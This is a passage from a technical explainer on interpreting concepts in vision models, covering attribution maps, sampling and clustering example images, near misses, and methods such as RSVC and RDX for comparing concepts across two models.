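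In a user study with 25 people per method, participants judged whether a black border around a photograph had influenced a model. Those given concept relevance maps and example images were right in 89% of the cases where it had and 73% of the cases where it had not. Those given Grad-CAM, a standard class heat map, were right in 75% and 53%. The study cannot show how much of the gain came from the maps, because only the first group saw example images. Participants also knew in advance to look for the border.

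### Concepts that fire away from the object

DINOv2 provides the clearest cases of a concept scoring highly in one part of an image because of something in another part. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 directions on the model's activations and ranked the directions by their importance for recognising ImageNet classes. For rabbits, foxes and cats, the top three included a direction that was active across most of the image except on the animal. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" concepts.

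Such a direction stops responding when the animal is removed from the picture and the background is left in place, although on a map of scores it looks like a background detector. To find which parts of the image cause the response, Fel and colleagues used RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the concept's score each time. Each pixel's value is the average score over the trials in which it was visible.

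A made-up example with two regions shows how this works. The concept is active on the grass around a rabbit:

| Visible | Concept's score |
|---|---|
| Rabbit and grass | 0.9 |
| Rabbit only | 0.6 |
| Grass only | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 |

The rabbit's value is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75, and the grass's is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. The average over all four trials is 0.4, so the rabbit matters much more than the grass, even though the concept is active on the grass. The animal was also consistently the most important region in the DINOv2 experiments.

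Fel and colleagues interpret these directions as "not the object, but the object exists". They suggest that spreading evidence over the background helps when something partly hides the object, since the classifier averages over all positions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The warning about heat maps is better supported. A map of scores would suggest that the model recognises rabbits by their surroundings.

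Milder forms of the problem seem to be common. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a test that starts with a blank image and restores the original image one patch at a time. Adding patches in order of attribution restored a direction's score much better than adding the highest-scoring patches first. Attribution order did modestly better even for directions that appeared to be local.

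Other experiments show how information moves between positions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds that in the middle layers of a transformer trained to count objects, the patches that contain an object also carry some information about the total count. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) identifies attention from patches to the [CLS] token as an important way that information about the whole image leaks into individual positions. This leak can give a position an unusually long activation vector, which can make it score highly for many concepts at once. An isolated bright cell in an empty sky is therefore a reason to check the cosine similarity too.

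Some concepts don't correspond to any part of the image. The version of DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues studied has four extra positions called registers, which, like [CLS], don't represent any patch. Hundreds of directions are active only on the registers, so their patch maps would be blank. Those that the researchers inspected respond to properties of the whole photograph, such as motion blur or lighting. Other directions are active only on the left or at the bottom of an image, whatever it shows. Averaging a concept's maps over many images quickly reveals these position-dependent directions.

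For a transformer, both kinds of map are therefore worth making. If they agree, the marked region is probably what the concept responds to. If they disagree, a caption should describe the cause and mention separately where the score appears. The main drawback is computing time. Fel and colleagues used 8,000 passes through the model for each map, so a grid of nine images would take 72,000. Gradient and relevance methods need far fewer.

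### Relying on the highest-scoring positions

Even when a concept is active on the right object, most of the object may score no higher than the background. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* by scoring every position in photographs with labelled objects and materials against concept directions in CLIP and in a Llama model that accepts images. In OpenSurfaces, one of the collections, only about 40% of the positions labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of positions from images without it, even at the best layer. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the maps for "animal" and "person" highlighted the same region, although there was no person.

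However, most images that contain a concept have at least one position that scores far above the background. Goldberg and colleagues call these positions SuperActivators. They tested a rule that reports a concept if the highest-scoring position in the image passes a threshold chosen on separate images. The table compares this rule with three alternatives for the Llama model, using directions from linear classifiers. The F1 score combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.

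| Image collection | Highest position | Mean of positions | [CLS] | Asking the model in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Pascal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of the scores on labelled positions passed the threshold. A lower threshold included too much background. SAE directions, however, performed about equally well at every threshold tested. Goldberg and colleagues suggest this is because SAE training already removes most weak activations.

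Their explanation for the pattern is that some attention heads both read and write along a concept's direction. In simplified form, such a head updates the score s of position i as follows:

sᵢ ← sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

The weight αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ), and λ and γ are positive constants. High-scoring positions therefore attend most to one another and gain the most. Suppose both constants are 1, and one position scores 2, another scores 1 and twenty score 0. After one update, the scores are about 3.42, 1.58 and 0.14. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.84, but the gap between the second and the rest only from 1 to 1.44. After many updates, the strongest positions would become alike again, but real models appear to have too few layers for this.

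The highest-scoring positions are good evidence that a concept is present, but they outline the object poorly. A threshold that keeps only the top 10% of scores on an object leaves about 90% of its labelled area unmarked.

Goldberg and colleagues also use these positions to improve attribution. They average the SuperActivator vectors in an image and look for the pixels that align the model's activations with that average instead of with the general concept direction. On COCO, the new maps matched the human outlines at least as well as the general direction's maps did for all nine attribution methods they tried. In one photograph, the general direction's map for "person" also highlighted jars and pans, while the new map concentrated on the person. But the averaged vectors also contain whatever else the model represents at those positions, such as the colour of the person's clothes, so the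 new map is less specific to the concept. And the human outlines are a fair test only for concepts that are active on the object they are named after.

### Masks, overlays and properties in the same place

A map can be displayed as a mask, which hides everything outside the marked region, or as a coloured overlay, which leaves the rest of the photograph visible. A mask stops viewers from naming something outside the region, which language models often do with overlays, as in the bird and branch example. But a mask also removes the context that makes a small fragment recognisable, and it makes a misleading map more persuasive. For a concept that is active everywhere except on the rabbit, a mask based on the scores would show only grass.

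Overlays keep the context but change the colours, which is a serious drawback if the concept might be a colour. Multiplying patches by their scores causes a similar problem because weakly active patches look dark. A thin outline around the region avoids both problems, and a masked copy beside it can show the details. In any display, all the images in a grid should share one scale or threshold.

A map cannot separate two properties that appear in the same place, such as colour and texture. Maps for "orange", "striped" and "fur" would all mark the same tiger, and a finer map would only trace the tiger more exactly. In the labelled images that Bau and colleagues used, a single pixel can count as "black", "cat" and "leg" at the same time. The map of the northern flicker marks the red spot on its head, but it does not show whether the model responds to the colour or the shape. The marked parts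 of the channel's other example images were all red, so Achtibat and colleagues concluded that colour mattered. Separating such properties requires images in which one appears without the other, such as a plain orange cat or a zebra.

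## Showing the full variety of images a concept responds to

A grid of top-activating images leaves out images that express the concept weakly, but sampling images across the range of scores includes them. The grid can also leave out a whole form of the concept if another form scores slightly higher. Grouping the high-scoring images by similarity and showing examples from each group can recover the missing forms.

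Suppose 100 images score highly for a concept. 80 show striped animals and 20 show striped fabrics, but the nine highest-scoring images all show animals. The usual nine-image grid would contain only zebras and tigers, so a viewer would probably name the concept "striped animals" and not learn that it also responds to fabrics.

### Sampling across the range of scores

A simple way to sample by strength is to sort the images by score, divide them into bands and show a few from each. The bands can contain equal numbers of images or cover equal ranges of scores, and the resulting grids can look very different. Suppose an SAE direction is active on 500 images, of which 10 score above 8, 40 score between 4 and 8, and 450 score below 4. If the grid shows every fiftieth image, starting from the top, nine of its ten images score below 4. Taking three images from each score range shows more of the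 strong examples but hides how rare they are, so each band needs a label with the number of images in it.

The top band suggests a name for the concept, and the middle band helps test that name. If the top images are all zebras but the middle ones include tigers and deckchairs, "zebra" is too narrow. If the middle ones are zebras half hidden behind a fence, the name still fits. Images that score just above zero are often there because of interference from other concepts, so they are weak evidence about this one.

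The meaning of the lowest-ranked images depends on how the score is computed. A plain dot product can be negative, so the lowest images are those whose activations point away from the concept's direction, and they may share a property of their own. With an SAE or a non-negative factorisation, most images tie at zero, so the "bottom-activating" ones are chosen arbitrarily. They still provide a contrast, and Gu and colleagues found that adding them to the top images made a language model 2 to 7 percentage points better at predicting which of two new images scores higher.

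Middle scores are the hardest to interpret because they may be noise. A beach photograph in the middle band for stripes could be there because of interference, or because the model is responding to ripples in the sand. One image isn't enough to tell, but 20 from each band might be. If the share with visible stripes falls steadily across the bands, say from 95% to 60% to 10%, the name is probably right and the other images are noise. If the middle-band images without visible stripes resemble one another, they more likely show a form of the concept that the viewer has missed.

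Low-scoring images also expose names that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that a common test of a description, asking people whether it fits the highly activating images, measures only recall, which is the share of active images that the description covers. "Animal" would have perfect recall for a concept that responds only to zebras, and someone would notice the mistake only by looking at low-scoring images of other animals.

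Recent studies of vision models still take most of their examples from the highest-scoring images. For each SAE direction, Chiaburu and colleagues take the ten images with the highest mean score. A language model writes a description from five of them, and the test uses the other five along with five random images. Images with middling scores can therefore appear only among the random five.

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares describing a neuron from five of its top 20 examples (ranks 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17) with describing it from five examples chosen at random from 23,000 image-text pairs. The score measures how well the description predicts the neuron's activations. For visual neurons, top examples scored 0.160 and random ones 0.140, while for text neurons the scores were 0.240 and 0.149. The test images also came from the top 20, which favours top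 sampling, so the small gap for visual neurons is weak evidence for relying on the top alone. The comparison doesn't show whether examples deliberately spread across the range of activations would have improved the descriptions.

Random sampling also finds few examples of a rare concept. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then weights crowdworkers' answers to correct for this. Suppose a concept is active on 1% of images, but these make up half of the sample. Each answer about an active image is then weighted by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and each answer about an inactive one by 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. Importance sampling cut the cost of having crowdworkers judge descriptions of neurons by a factor of about 30.

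### Near misses

Most low-scoring images differ from the top ones in almost every respect. If the top images show zebras on grassland, a photograph of a kitchen does not help a viewer decide whether the concept represents zebras or stripes, but a photograph of a brown horse on the same grassland does. Images that resemble the top ones but score low are called near misses.

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, present a method called FALCON that finds near misses automatically. They apply it mainly to single channels in a model's final layer:

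1. Scale every image's activation vector to length 1.
2. Collect the images on which the channel exceeds a high threshold, and average their vectors without that channel.
3. From the whole probe set, keep the images on which the channel is below its mean but the other channels have a dot product of at least 0.7 with the average.

If a concept is represented by a direction v of length 1 that combines several channels, one could remove the concept from each vector x by computing x − (x · v)v, then compare the remaining vectors.

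FALCON describes a concept in words and uses the near misses to correct the description. It crops the top images to the active region, matches the crops to captions with CLIP, and collects the words that recur. It then discards any word that also describes the near misses. For one channel, the two best-scoring words were "white" and "dog". The near misses included white dogs, so FALCON discarded both words, leaving "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". A komondor is a dog whose white coat hangs in cords. For another channel, the near misses were vans and similar vehicles, and the remaining words included "ambulance" and "side".

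A near miss shows that the properties it shares with the top images are not enough to activate the concept, but those properties may still be necessary. The white dogs with low scores rule out "white dog" as the whole concept, but the channel may still respond to cords only when a dog is present. An image of cords without a dog, such as a mop, would test this.

In a user study on 115 channels, people saw the top images and the near misses and chose the words that best described only the top images. They chose FALCON's words 86% of the time, MILAN's generated descriptions 13% of the time, and Network Dissection's words less than 1% of the time. The question favoured FALCON, the only one of the three methods that used the near misses. FALCON also needs channels with at least 11 very strong examples. With the threshold that Kalibhat and colleagues chose, 0.7% of the channels in a ResNet50 trained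 with labels met this requirement, as did 26% in BYOL, a model trained without labels.

Comparing images with an average works badly for a concept that takes several forms. Suppose the 80 animals all have the same unit vector in the other channels, the 20 fabrics all share a different one, and the two vectors are at right angles. The average is then 0.8 times the animal vector plus 0.2 times the fabric vector. A plain brown horse that matches the animals has a dot product of 0.8 with the average and counts as a near miss. A plain tablecloth that matches the fabrics has a dot product of only 0.2, so the method would never show it.

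Matching near misses to individual images avoids this problem. Gu and colleagues matched images this way to build a test for explanations of SAE directions, and the same rules would work for choosing images to display. The two images in a pair must be more alike in their overall activations than 99% of random pairs. One must score above the 85th percentile for the direction, and the other must have less than 15% of the first image's score. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the scores must also be more than 60 percentile points apart. Percentiles adapt to the model and the probe set, unlike a fixed threshold of 0.7. But some directions have too few pairs that meet these conditions, and Gu and colleagues used only directions with at least five.

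### Grouping the high-scoring images by kind

To show different forms of a concept, one can cluster its high-scoring images and display a few from each cluster. The clustering has to include many more images than the grid displays, because clustering only the top nine in the stripes example would just divide the animals into groups. Fifty images can be enough to reveal a second pattern. Most of the top 50 patches for one of Sharma's directions showed the cockpits of old warplanes, but a few showed noses.

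Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call the forms facets. They studied a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, using this procedure:

1. Collect the images. For a neuron that represents a class, they took all of that class's roughly 1,300 training photographs. For other neurons, they took the 2% of 50,000 validation images that activated the neuron most, which is 1,000 images.
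2. Describe each image by the activations of a late layer, which in this network are 4,096 numbers.
3. Reduce these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the images differ most. Then reduce them to two with t-SNE, which places similar images close together on a map.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of ten centres and moves the centres until the clusters stop changing.
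5. Take the 15 images nearest each centre.

Nguyen and colleagues average the 15 images and use the result as the starting point for a synthetic picture, but the clusters of photographs are informative by themselves. The clusters for "bell pepper" separated single red peppers, groups of red ones, yellow ones, and green ones still on the plant. Those for "movie theater" showed interiors with rows of seats and façades by day or night, and one cluster for "bow tie" showed cats wearing them.

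The class examples show how much photographs with the same label vary, but the neuron may not respond to all of that variety. One bell pepper cluster contained stuffed peppers, but the synthetic picture that started from it showed no stuffing. The neuron may respond weakly to stuffing or not at all. The pool of images for a concept should therefore be chosen by the concept's scores instead of by a label, as in the procedure for the other neurons.

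Among those neurons, the ones in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. In later layers, the facets differed in pose and colour, and in still later layers they differed in the number and type of objects. The published examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common these differences are. One neuron in the sixth layer responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether it mixed several concepts or represented something like "underwater", and clusters alone are not enough to tell.

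The clusters also depend on how similarity is measured. A measure dominated by colour might group zebras with black-and-white shirts, and tigers with orange scarves, which would hide the division between animals and fabrics. Activations from the model under study reveal the distinctions that model makes, while another model's activations may separate images that the studied model treats alike. Whole photographs often cluster by background, so clustering crops, or the activation vectors at the positions where the concept is active, works better. For neurons in convolutional layers, Nguyen and colleagues used the vector at a single position.

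Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, cluster images by what the model uses to classify them. Their method, PCX, computes the relevance of every channel to the class score, which gives each training image of a class a vector of relevances. PCX then describes the distribution of these vectors ν as a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds:

p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

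Each cloud has a centre μᵢ, a covariance matrix Σᵢ that describes its width and tilt, and a weight λᵢ. The weights add up to 1. The centres are the prototypes, and the images nearest to each centre illustrate it. With eight prototypes per class, the hen prototypes separated brown, white and black hens, and the polar bear prototypes separated bears on ice, in water and against a grey background. The "tiger cat" class had a prototype for actual tigers, which had been mislabelled.

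In a test by Dreyer and colleagues, relevance vectors distinguished similar classes much better than activations did. The task was to assign new photographs to one of eight related animal classes, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Relevance vectors gave the right class for 56%, 67% and 71% of the photographs in three networks, compared with 28%, 40% and 36% for each channel's maximum activation. However, relevance is computed from a class score, so it should be particularly good at separating classes, and the test does not show that it is equally good at separating forms of one concept. To use PCX for a single concept, one would fit the mixture to the concept's high-scoring images.

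Both methods require a judgement about how many clusters to use. K-means set to ten clusters will return ten, even if the images form one continuous cloud. Using too few clusters can hide some of the forms a concept takes. A single PCX prototype for "fireboat" showed boats spraying water, and a second was needed to show that the network also recognised boats that were not spraying. Using more prototypes made the assignment of photographs to classes more accurate, but the prototypes changed more when Dreyer and colleagues refitted them on different subsets of the images. It is therefore sensible to repeat the clustering on subsets and keep only the groups that reappear.

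A Gaussian mixture also needs many images. In a layer with 512 channels, each covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries, but dividing a class of 1,300 images among eight prototypes leaves only about 160 images for each. For a small pool of images, k-means is probably the better choice. In the test with eight animal classes, it was right for 56%, 63% and 67% of the photographs, only slightly behind the mixture.

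FALCON groups images without requiring the number of groups to be chosen. It lists the channels that are strongly active in each image, then groups images with the same list if there are more than ten of them and they are similar according to CLIP. One channel in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, responded to both red-capped mushrooms and underwater corals. The images that also activated a second channel showed only morel mushrooms, while those that also activated a third showed coral reefs.

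### Three grids from the same hundred images

The table shows what each sampling method would select in the stripes example. The range grid contains the top image and eight drawn at random from ranks 10 to 100. For the cluster grid, we assume that the clustering has separated animals from fabrics.

| Grid | Striped animals | Striped fabrics |
|---|---|---|
| Nine highest scores | 9 | 0 |
| Spread over the 100 images | usually 7 or 8 | usually 1 or 2 |
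| Two clusters | 5 | 4 |

The range grid contains 1.8 fabrics on average, but about one in eight such grids would contain none, and a viewer could dismiss a lone scarf among eight animals as noise. The cluster grid shows four fabrics together, which are hard to dismiss, but it makes them look almost as common as the animals. Printing "80 images" and "20 images" next to the groups corrects this. With three clusters, k-means might separate zebras from tigers and leave the fabrics mixed in with one of them, so trying several numbers of clusters is useful.

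A grid with one row per cluster and one column per score band combines the two kinds of sampling. Two clusters, three bands and three images in each cell make 18 images, and three near misses per cluster bring the total to 24. That is manageable for one concept, but a dictionary with 49,152 directions would need almost 1.2 million images, compared with about 440,000 for ordinary nine-image grids.

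The MonoSemanticity score can help choose which directions need the larger grid, and it takes little compute. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes it as the average similarity between the images that strongly activate a direction, weighted by their activations. The stripes example would score about 0.68 if all 100 activations were equal and the similarity between images were 1 within a group and 0 across groups. A low score can mean either one varied concept or several unrelated ones, and either way nine top images are likely to be too few.

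## Over-predicted and under-predicted images: comparing a concept across two models

Near misses and clusters show what a concept responds to by contrasting images within one model. We can also compare two models by using the second model's activations to estimate how strongly the concept activates in the first. Some images will be over-predicted, meaning the estimate is much too high, and others under-predicted, meaning it is much too low. These images often reveal a property that is part of the concept in one model but not in the other.

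Kondapaneni and colleagues turned this idea into a method called RSVC, after their paper's title. Most older methods for comparing two networks give a single number for a pair of layers, while RSVC gives one for each concept, along with images that help explain it.

### Predicting a concept from another model's activations

The procedure works on one class at a time:

1. Use CRAFT to extract ten concepts from each model's patches.
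2. Combine the two sets of patches. Keeping the directions fixed, compute every concept's coefficient for every patch, so that both models have scores for the same images.
3. Train a linear regression to predict the first model's coefficients from the second model's activations.
4. On new images, measure the correlation between the predicted and real coefficients of each concept.

If A₂ contains the second model's activations and U₁ the first model's coefficients, the regression looks for the weights B that minimise

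(1/n) Σ (A₂B − U₁)² + λ‖B‖₁

The first term is the average squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. The prediction then depends on fewer neurons and is less likely to fit quirks of the training patches. Kondapaneni and colleagues set λ to 0.1, train five regressions on different subsets and average their weights. The two models can have different architectures, because the regression uses only their activations. The same method can also predict the second model's concepts from the first.

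The regression usually gives higher similarity than the simpler method of correlating the two models' concepts directly and keeping the best match for each. Suppose one factorisation puts a dog's ears and snout into a single concept, and the other separates them. No single match would be very good, even though both models represent both parts, but the regression can combine the two separate concepts.

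Even a model's own activations do not predict its coefficients perfectly, because the coefficients come from an approximate, non-negative fit. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore train a second regression on the first model's own activations. If this same-model score is low, a low score between models is weak evidence that the models differ. They found low same-model scores for some important concepts in vision transformers.

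### Three grids for one concept

The table shows made-up coefficients for six patches.

| Patch | Real | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

Patches 1 and 2 have the highest real and the highest predicted coefficients, so grids showing the top two patches for each would be identical. But the correlation between real and predicted coefficients is only about 0.54, and it would be above 0.99 without patches 3 and 5. A viewer needs to see these two patches, because patch 5 is over-predicted by 0.6 and patch 3 is under-predicted by 0.5.

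The top images tend to agree partly because the regression minimises squared error. For a typical concept, most patches have coefficients near zero. Predicting zero for patch 1 would add 0.81 to the total squared error, while predicting zero for patch 4 would add only 0.01. Getting the highest coefficients right therefore reduces the error most, even if it requires combining several loosely related neurons. This makes matching top images weak evidence that the two models share a concept.

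RSVC shows three grids of nine or ten patches. The first contains the patches with the highest real coefficients, the second the most over-predicted patches and the third the most under-predicted. Each grid includes at most one patch per image. RSVC excludes the ten patches with the highest real coefficients from the other two grids, so the under-predicted grid does not repeat the first.

Even so, the under-predicted grid often resembles a weaker version of the first, because a regression with imperfect information pulls its predictions towards the average. With ordinary least squares and a correlation of 0.5, patches whose real coefficient is two standard deviations above the mean get a predicted value only half a standard deviation above it, on average. The L1 penalty pulls predictions even closer to the average. Under-predicted patches may therefore well show the concept. It is more informative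 to compare them with patches that have similar real coefficients but small errors, such as patches 3 and 2 in the table. A fourth grid of well-predicted patches would make this comparison easy.

### A pink square that only one model uses

Kondapaneni and colleagues used the pink square mentioned earlier to test RSVC on a known difference. They trained two ResNet-18 networks from scratch on photographs of birds, some of which had the square added at a random position. For the first network, the square appeared in 70% of the photographs of one species, the common eider, so it was a useful clue. For the second, it appeared in 50% of the photographs of every species, so it didn't help to tell them apart.

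In the first network, one eider concept responded mainly to the square. The correlation between its real coefficients and those predicted from the second network was close to zero. The under-predicted patches contained the square, while the over-predicted patches showed background without it. Two other concepts, for the eider's black and white plumage and for water, had high similarity across the two networks, so the low score was specific to the concept that differed.

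This is good evidence that RSVC can detect a missing concept, but it is an easy case because the square is artificial and conspicuous, and the second network was trained to ignore it. The result also applies only to the layer compared. Earlier layers of the second network presumably register the square in some form, since its pixels clearly differ from water.

### Properties that the second model merges or lacks

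In an example using ordinary photographs, Kondapaneni and colleagues used ViT-S, a small vision transformer, to predict the coefficients of a ResNet50 concept for the class "barbell". The concept's top patches show hands or arms lifting a barbell, often with the uprights of a squat rack. The over-predicted patches mainly showed weight plates and gym equipment, while the under-predicted ones showed hands, people and squat racks. They concluded that ViT-S does not represent hands lifting weights as a concept.

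The over-predicted grid is useful even to someone with no interest in ViT-S. From the top patches alone, a viewer could reasonably name the concept "barbells". The over-predicted patches show similar equipment that the ResNet50 concept hardly responds to, so the viewer can narrow the name down to the act of lifting.

The table gives more of the published cases. ViT-L is a large vision transformer, and MAE is a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The birds-only network is a ResNet-18, compared with another trained on both birds and cars.

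| Concept and its model | Predicted from | Over-predicted patches | Suggested interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rugby player's arms with the ball, ResNet50 | ResNet-18 | Close-ups of balls, players' legs | Legs and balls have separate features, but arms may not |
| Whale lying along the surface, ViT-L | ViT-S | Whales raising their heads or tails | Calm and breaching whales are merged |
| Racing stripe on a sports car, birds-and-cars network | Birds-only network | Blue cars of various models | The stripe is partly merged with the colour blue |
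| Mixed fruit including strawberries, ViT-S | ResNet50 | Strawberries alone | The mixture is not represented |
| Blue jay's tail, DINO | MAE | No clear pattern | Nothing close to the concept is available |

A coherent over-predicted grid can arise in two ways. The second model may have a single feature that covers both the concept and the over-predicted images, as the whale case suggests. Or it may have several features that the regression combines as a substitute for the one it lacks, as in the rugby case. The photographs do not show which explanation is correct.

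Looking at the neurons that the regression uses can help explain its errors. Kondapaneni and colleagues did this for a ResNet-50 concept of volleyball players in action, predicted from ResNet-18. They shuffled one neuron's values at a time across the patches and measured how much worse the predictions became. One of the six most important neurons responded to the edges of volleyball nets and to other grid-like textures, which explains why the regression over-predicted close-ups of nets and grids.

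They also gave the barbell concept's top and over-predicted grids to GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images. It described people exercising in the first grid and equipment with fewer people in the second. An observer who hasn't worked on the method can therefore see the difference, but this doesn't show that the difference caused the prediction errors. The published cases were also chosen partly because they were easy to interpret.

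The choice of second model affects what the grids can show. If the two models are nearly identical, their disagreements will be mainly noise, while a much weaker second model may over-predict images that have nothing in common, as in the blue jay case. For interpreting a concept, the best second model is probably one that represents related properties but divides them up differently.

### The replacement test

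Two models can disagree about a concept on images where it has no influence on the answer. The replacement test measures whether the disagreement matters to the first model:

1. Take the first model's real coefficients for all ten concepts.
2. Replace the coefficients of one concept with those predicted from the second model.
3. Rebuild the activations from the coefficients and directions, and pass them through the rest of the first model.
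4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with coefficients predicted from the first model's own activations, then compare the results.

Comparing the result with step 4 separates the effect of the second model from the regression's own error. Kondapaneni and colleagues measured how far apart the two sets of rebuilt activations were, how much the class probabilities differed, and how often the predicted class was the same.

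The comparisons paired ResNet-18 with ResNet50, ResNet50 with ViT-S, ViT-S with ViT-L, and DINO with MAE. Lower similarity led to larger changes in the activations. But the class probabilities changed only if the concept was important to the class, so a concept could be almost unpredictable and still make no difference to the model's answers. Importance was measured with integrated gradients, which increases the coefficients gradually from zero to their real values and averages the gradient of the class score along the way.

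Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. Some important concepts had low similarity, but much of the overall difference between models came from concepts with moderate importance and moderate similarity. For DINO and MAE, small drops in similarity changed the answers about as much as larger drops did for the other pairs, so there is no general cut-off above which two concepts are similar enough.

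The test shows that the predicted coefficients would change the first model's answers, but it doesn't show why they are wrong. A viewer could be right that a barbell concept matters but wrong that hands are what ViT-S fails to represent.

### What a linear regression cannot establish

A failed prediction doesn't prove that the second model lacks the concept. Suppose the first model's concept is present only when a patch contains both hands and a barbell, and the second model has a perfect feature for each. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear prediction is:

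| Patch contains | Real | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and barbell | 1 | 0.75 |
| Hands only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Barbell only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |

The regression over-predicts barbells without hands, even though the second model distinguishes all four cases perfectly. The correlation here is 0.82, but it falls to about 0.43 if hands and barbells each appear independently in 10% of patches. A later, non-linear layer could easily combine the two features, so "hands lifting barbells is not represented" is a claim about linear features at the layer being compared.

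The score also depends on the settings. A stronger L1 penalty lowers the similarity, and extracting more concepts per class adds a disproportionate number of dissimilar ones. Some classes also provide as few as five training images, or 80 patches, for the regression.

The similarity between two copies of one model that differ only in their random seed is a useful baseline. Two copies of DINO, fine-tuned on the same bird photographs with different seeds, had an average similarity of 0.89, while DINO and MAE had 0.80. A change of seed alone would therefore be expected to account for more than half of the gap between 0.80 and 1. In another experiment, removing 169 waterbird classes from a network's training data added only slightly more dissimilar concepts than changing the seed did, while adding photographs of cars had a much larger effect.

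A *successful* prediction doesn't show that the second model has a matching concept, either. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish translation, which maps one model's activations to another's, from concept consistency, which requires the two models' concepts to match one to one. They trained linked SAEs on an ordinary vision transformer, on DINOv2, and on SigLIP, which matches images with text. The table shows the results of training for each goal; higher scores are better.

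| Trained for | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.14 | 0 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Success at one goal did not reliably bring success at the other. These SAEs differ from RSVC's regression, but the distinction applies to both. The regression shows that the second model contains the information needed to estimate a concept, whether in one feature or spread over fifty, but it does not show that the model uses that information in its own decisions.

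Another approach is to learn one dictionary for several models, as in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). This avoids matching separate sets of concepts, but the method itself can introduce differences. A crosscoder, for example, sums the outputs of the models' encoders into one shared list of scores. Dhimoila and colleagues found a consistency score of 0.79 with the shared list and 0 when they used each encoder separately. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that concepts that appear exclusive to one model can partly result from how the crosscoder was trained.

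### Identical grids from models with different accuracy

RSVC still starts from a separate dictionary for each model. A later paper, *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025), shows that dictionaries can miss the difference between two similar models, particularly if the viewer sees only the top images.

*Representational Difference Explanations* trained a small convolutional network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s from the MNIST collection. It compared a version saved during the first pass through the training data, when the network was 94% accurate, with one saved after five passes, when it was 98% accurate. Non-negative matrix factorisation with three concepts gave practically the same image grids for both versions, and k-means clustering had the same problem. An SAE gave different grids, but they misleadingly suggested that the weaker version separated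 the digits better. Readers can try to match the grids to the versions on the paper's project page.

Both versions had a concept that responded most strongly to 5s, so both grids showed clear 5s. The difference was in the lower coefficients, where the weaker version's concept responded more to 3s and 8s. These responses were too weak to appear in the grid, but they help explain the mistakes.

Top images can still help people with the easier task of recognising that two concepts correspond. In a study by Dhimoila and colleagues, people saw the top images for one model's direction and chose which of two grids came from the matching direction in another model. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for directions that scored well on alignment as for directions from SAEs trained without alignment. But a viewer who correctly matches two concepts for 5s may not notice that one of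 them also responds to 8s.

### RDX: searching for images that only one model groups together

Kondapaneni and colleagues propose an alternative, RDX, which looks for groups of images that are close together in model A but far apart in model B. For each image i, RDX first ranks all the other images from nearest to farthest in A, and D_A(i, j) is image j's place in that ranking. It does the same for B. Ranks can be compared across the two models even if distances are larger in one than in the other.

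Simply subtracting the ranks would give too much weight to images that both models consider unrelated. If an image falls from 500th place to 600th, the models hardly disagree about it. If it falls from 1st place to 101st, one model considers it the closest match and the other does not. RDX therefore uses a locally biased difference:

G(i, j) = tanh(γ × (D_A(i, j) − D_B(i, j)) / min(D_A(i, j), D_B(i, j)))

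The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ controls how quickly it reaches those limits. With γ = 0.1, the two examples give:

| Rank in A | Rank in B | Difference | Divided by smaller rank | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 600 | −100 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 101 | −100 | −100 | almost −1 |

A negative value means the images are closer in A. RDX converts G into an affinity, exp(−5G), which is about 1.1 for the first pair and 148 for the second. It then averages the affinities in the two directions, because j can be the nearest neighbour of i without i being the nearest neighbour of j.

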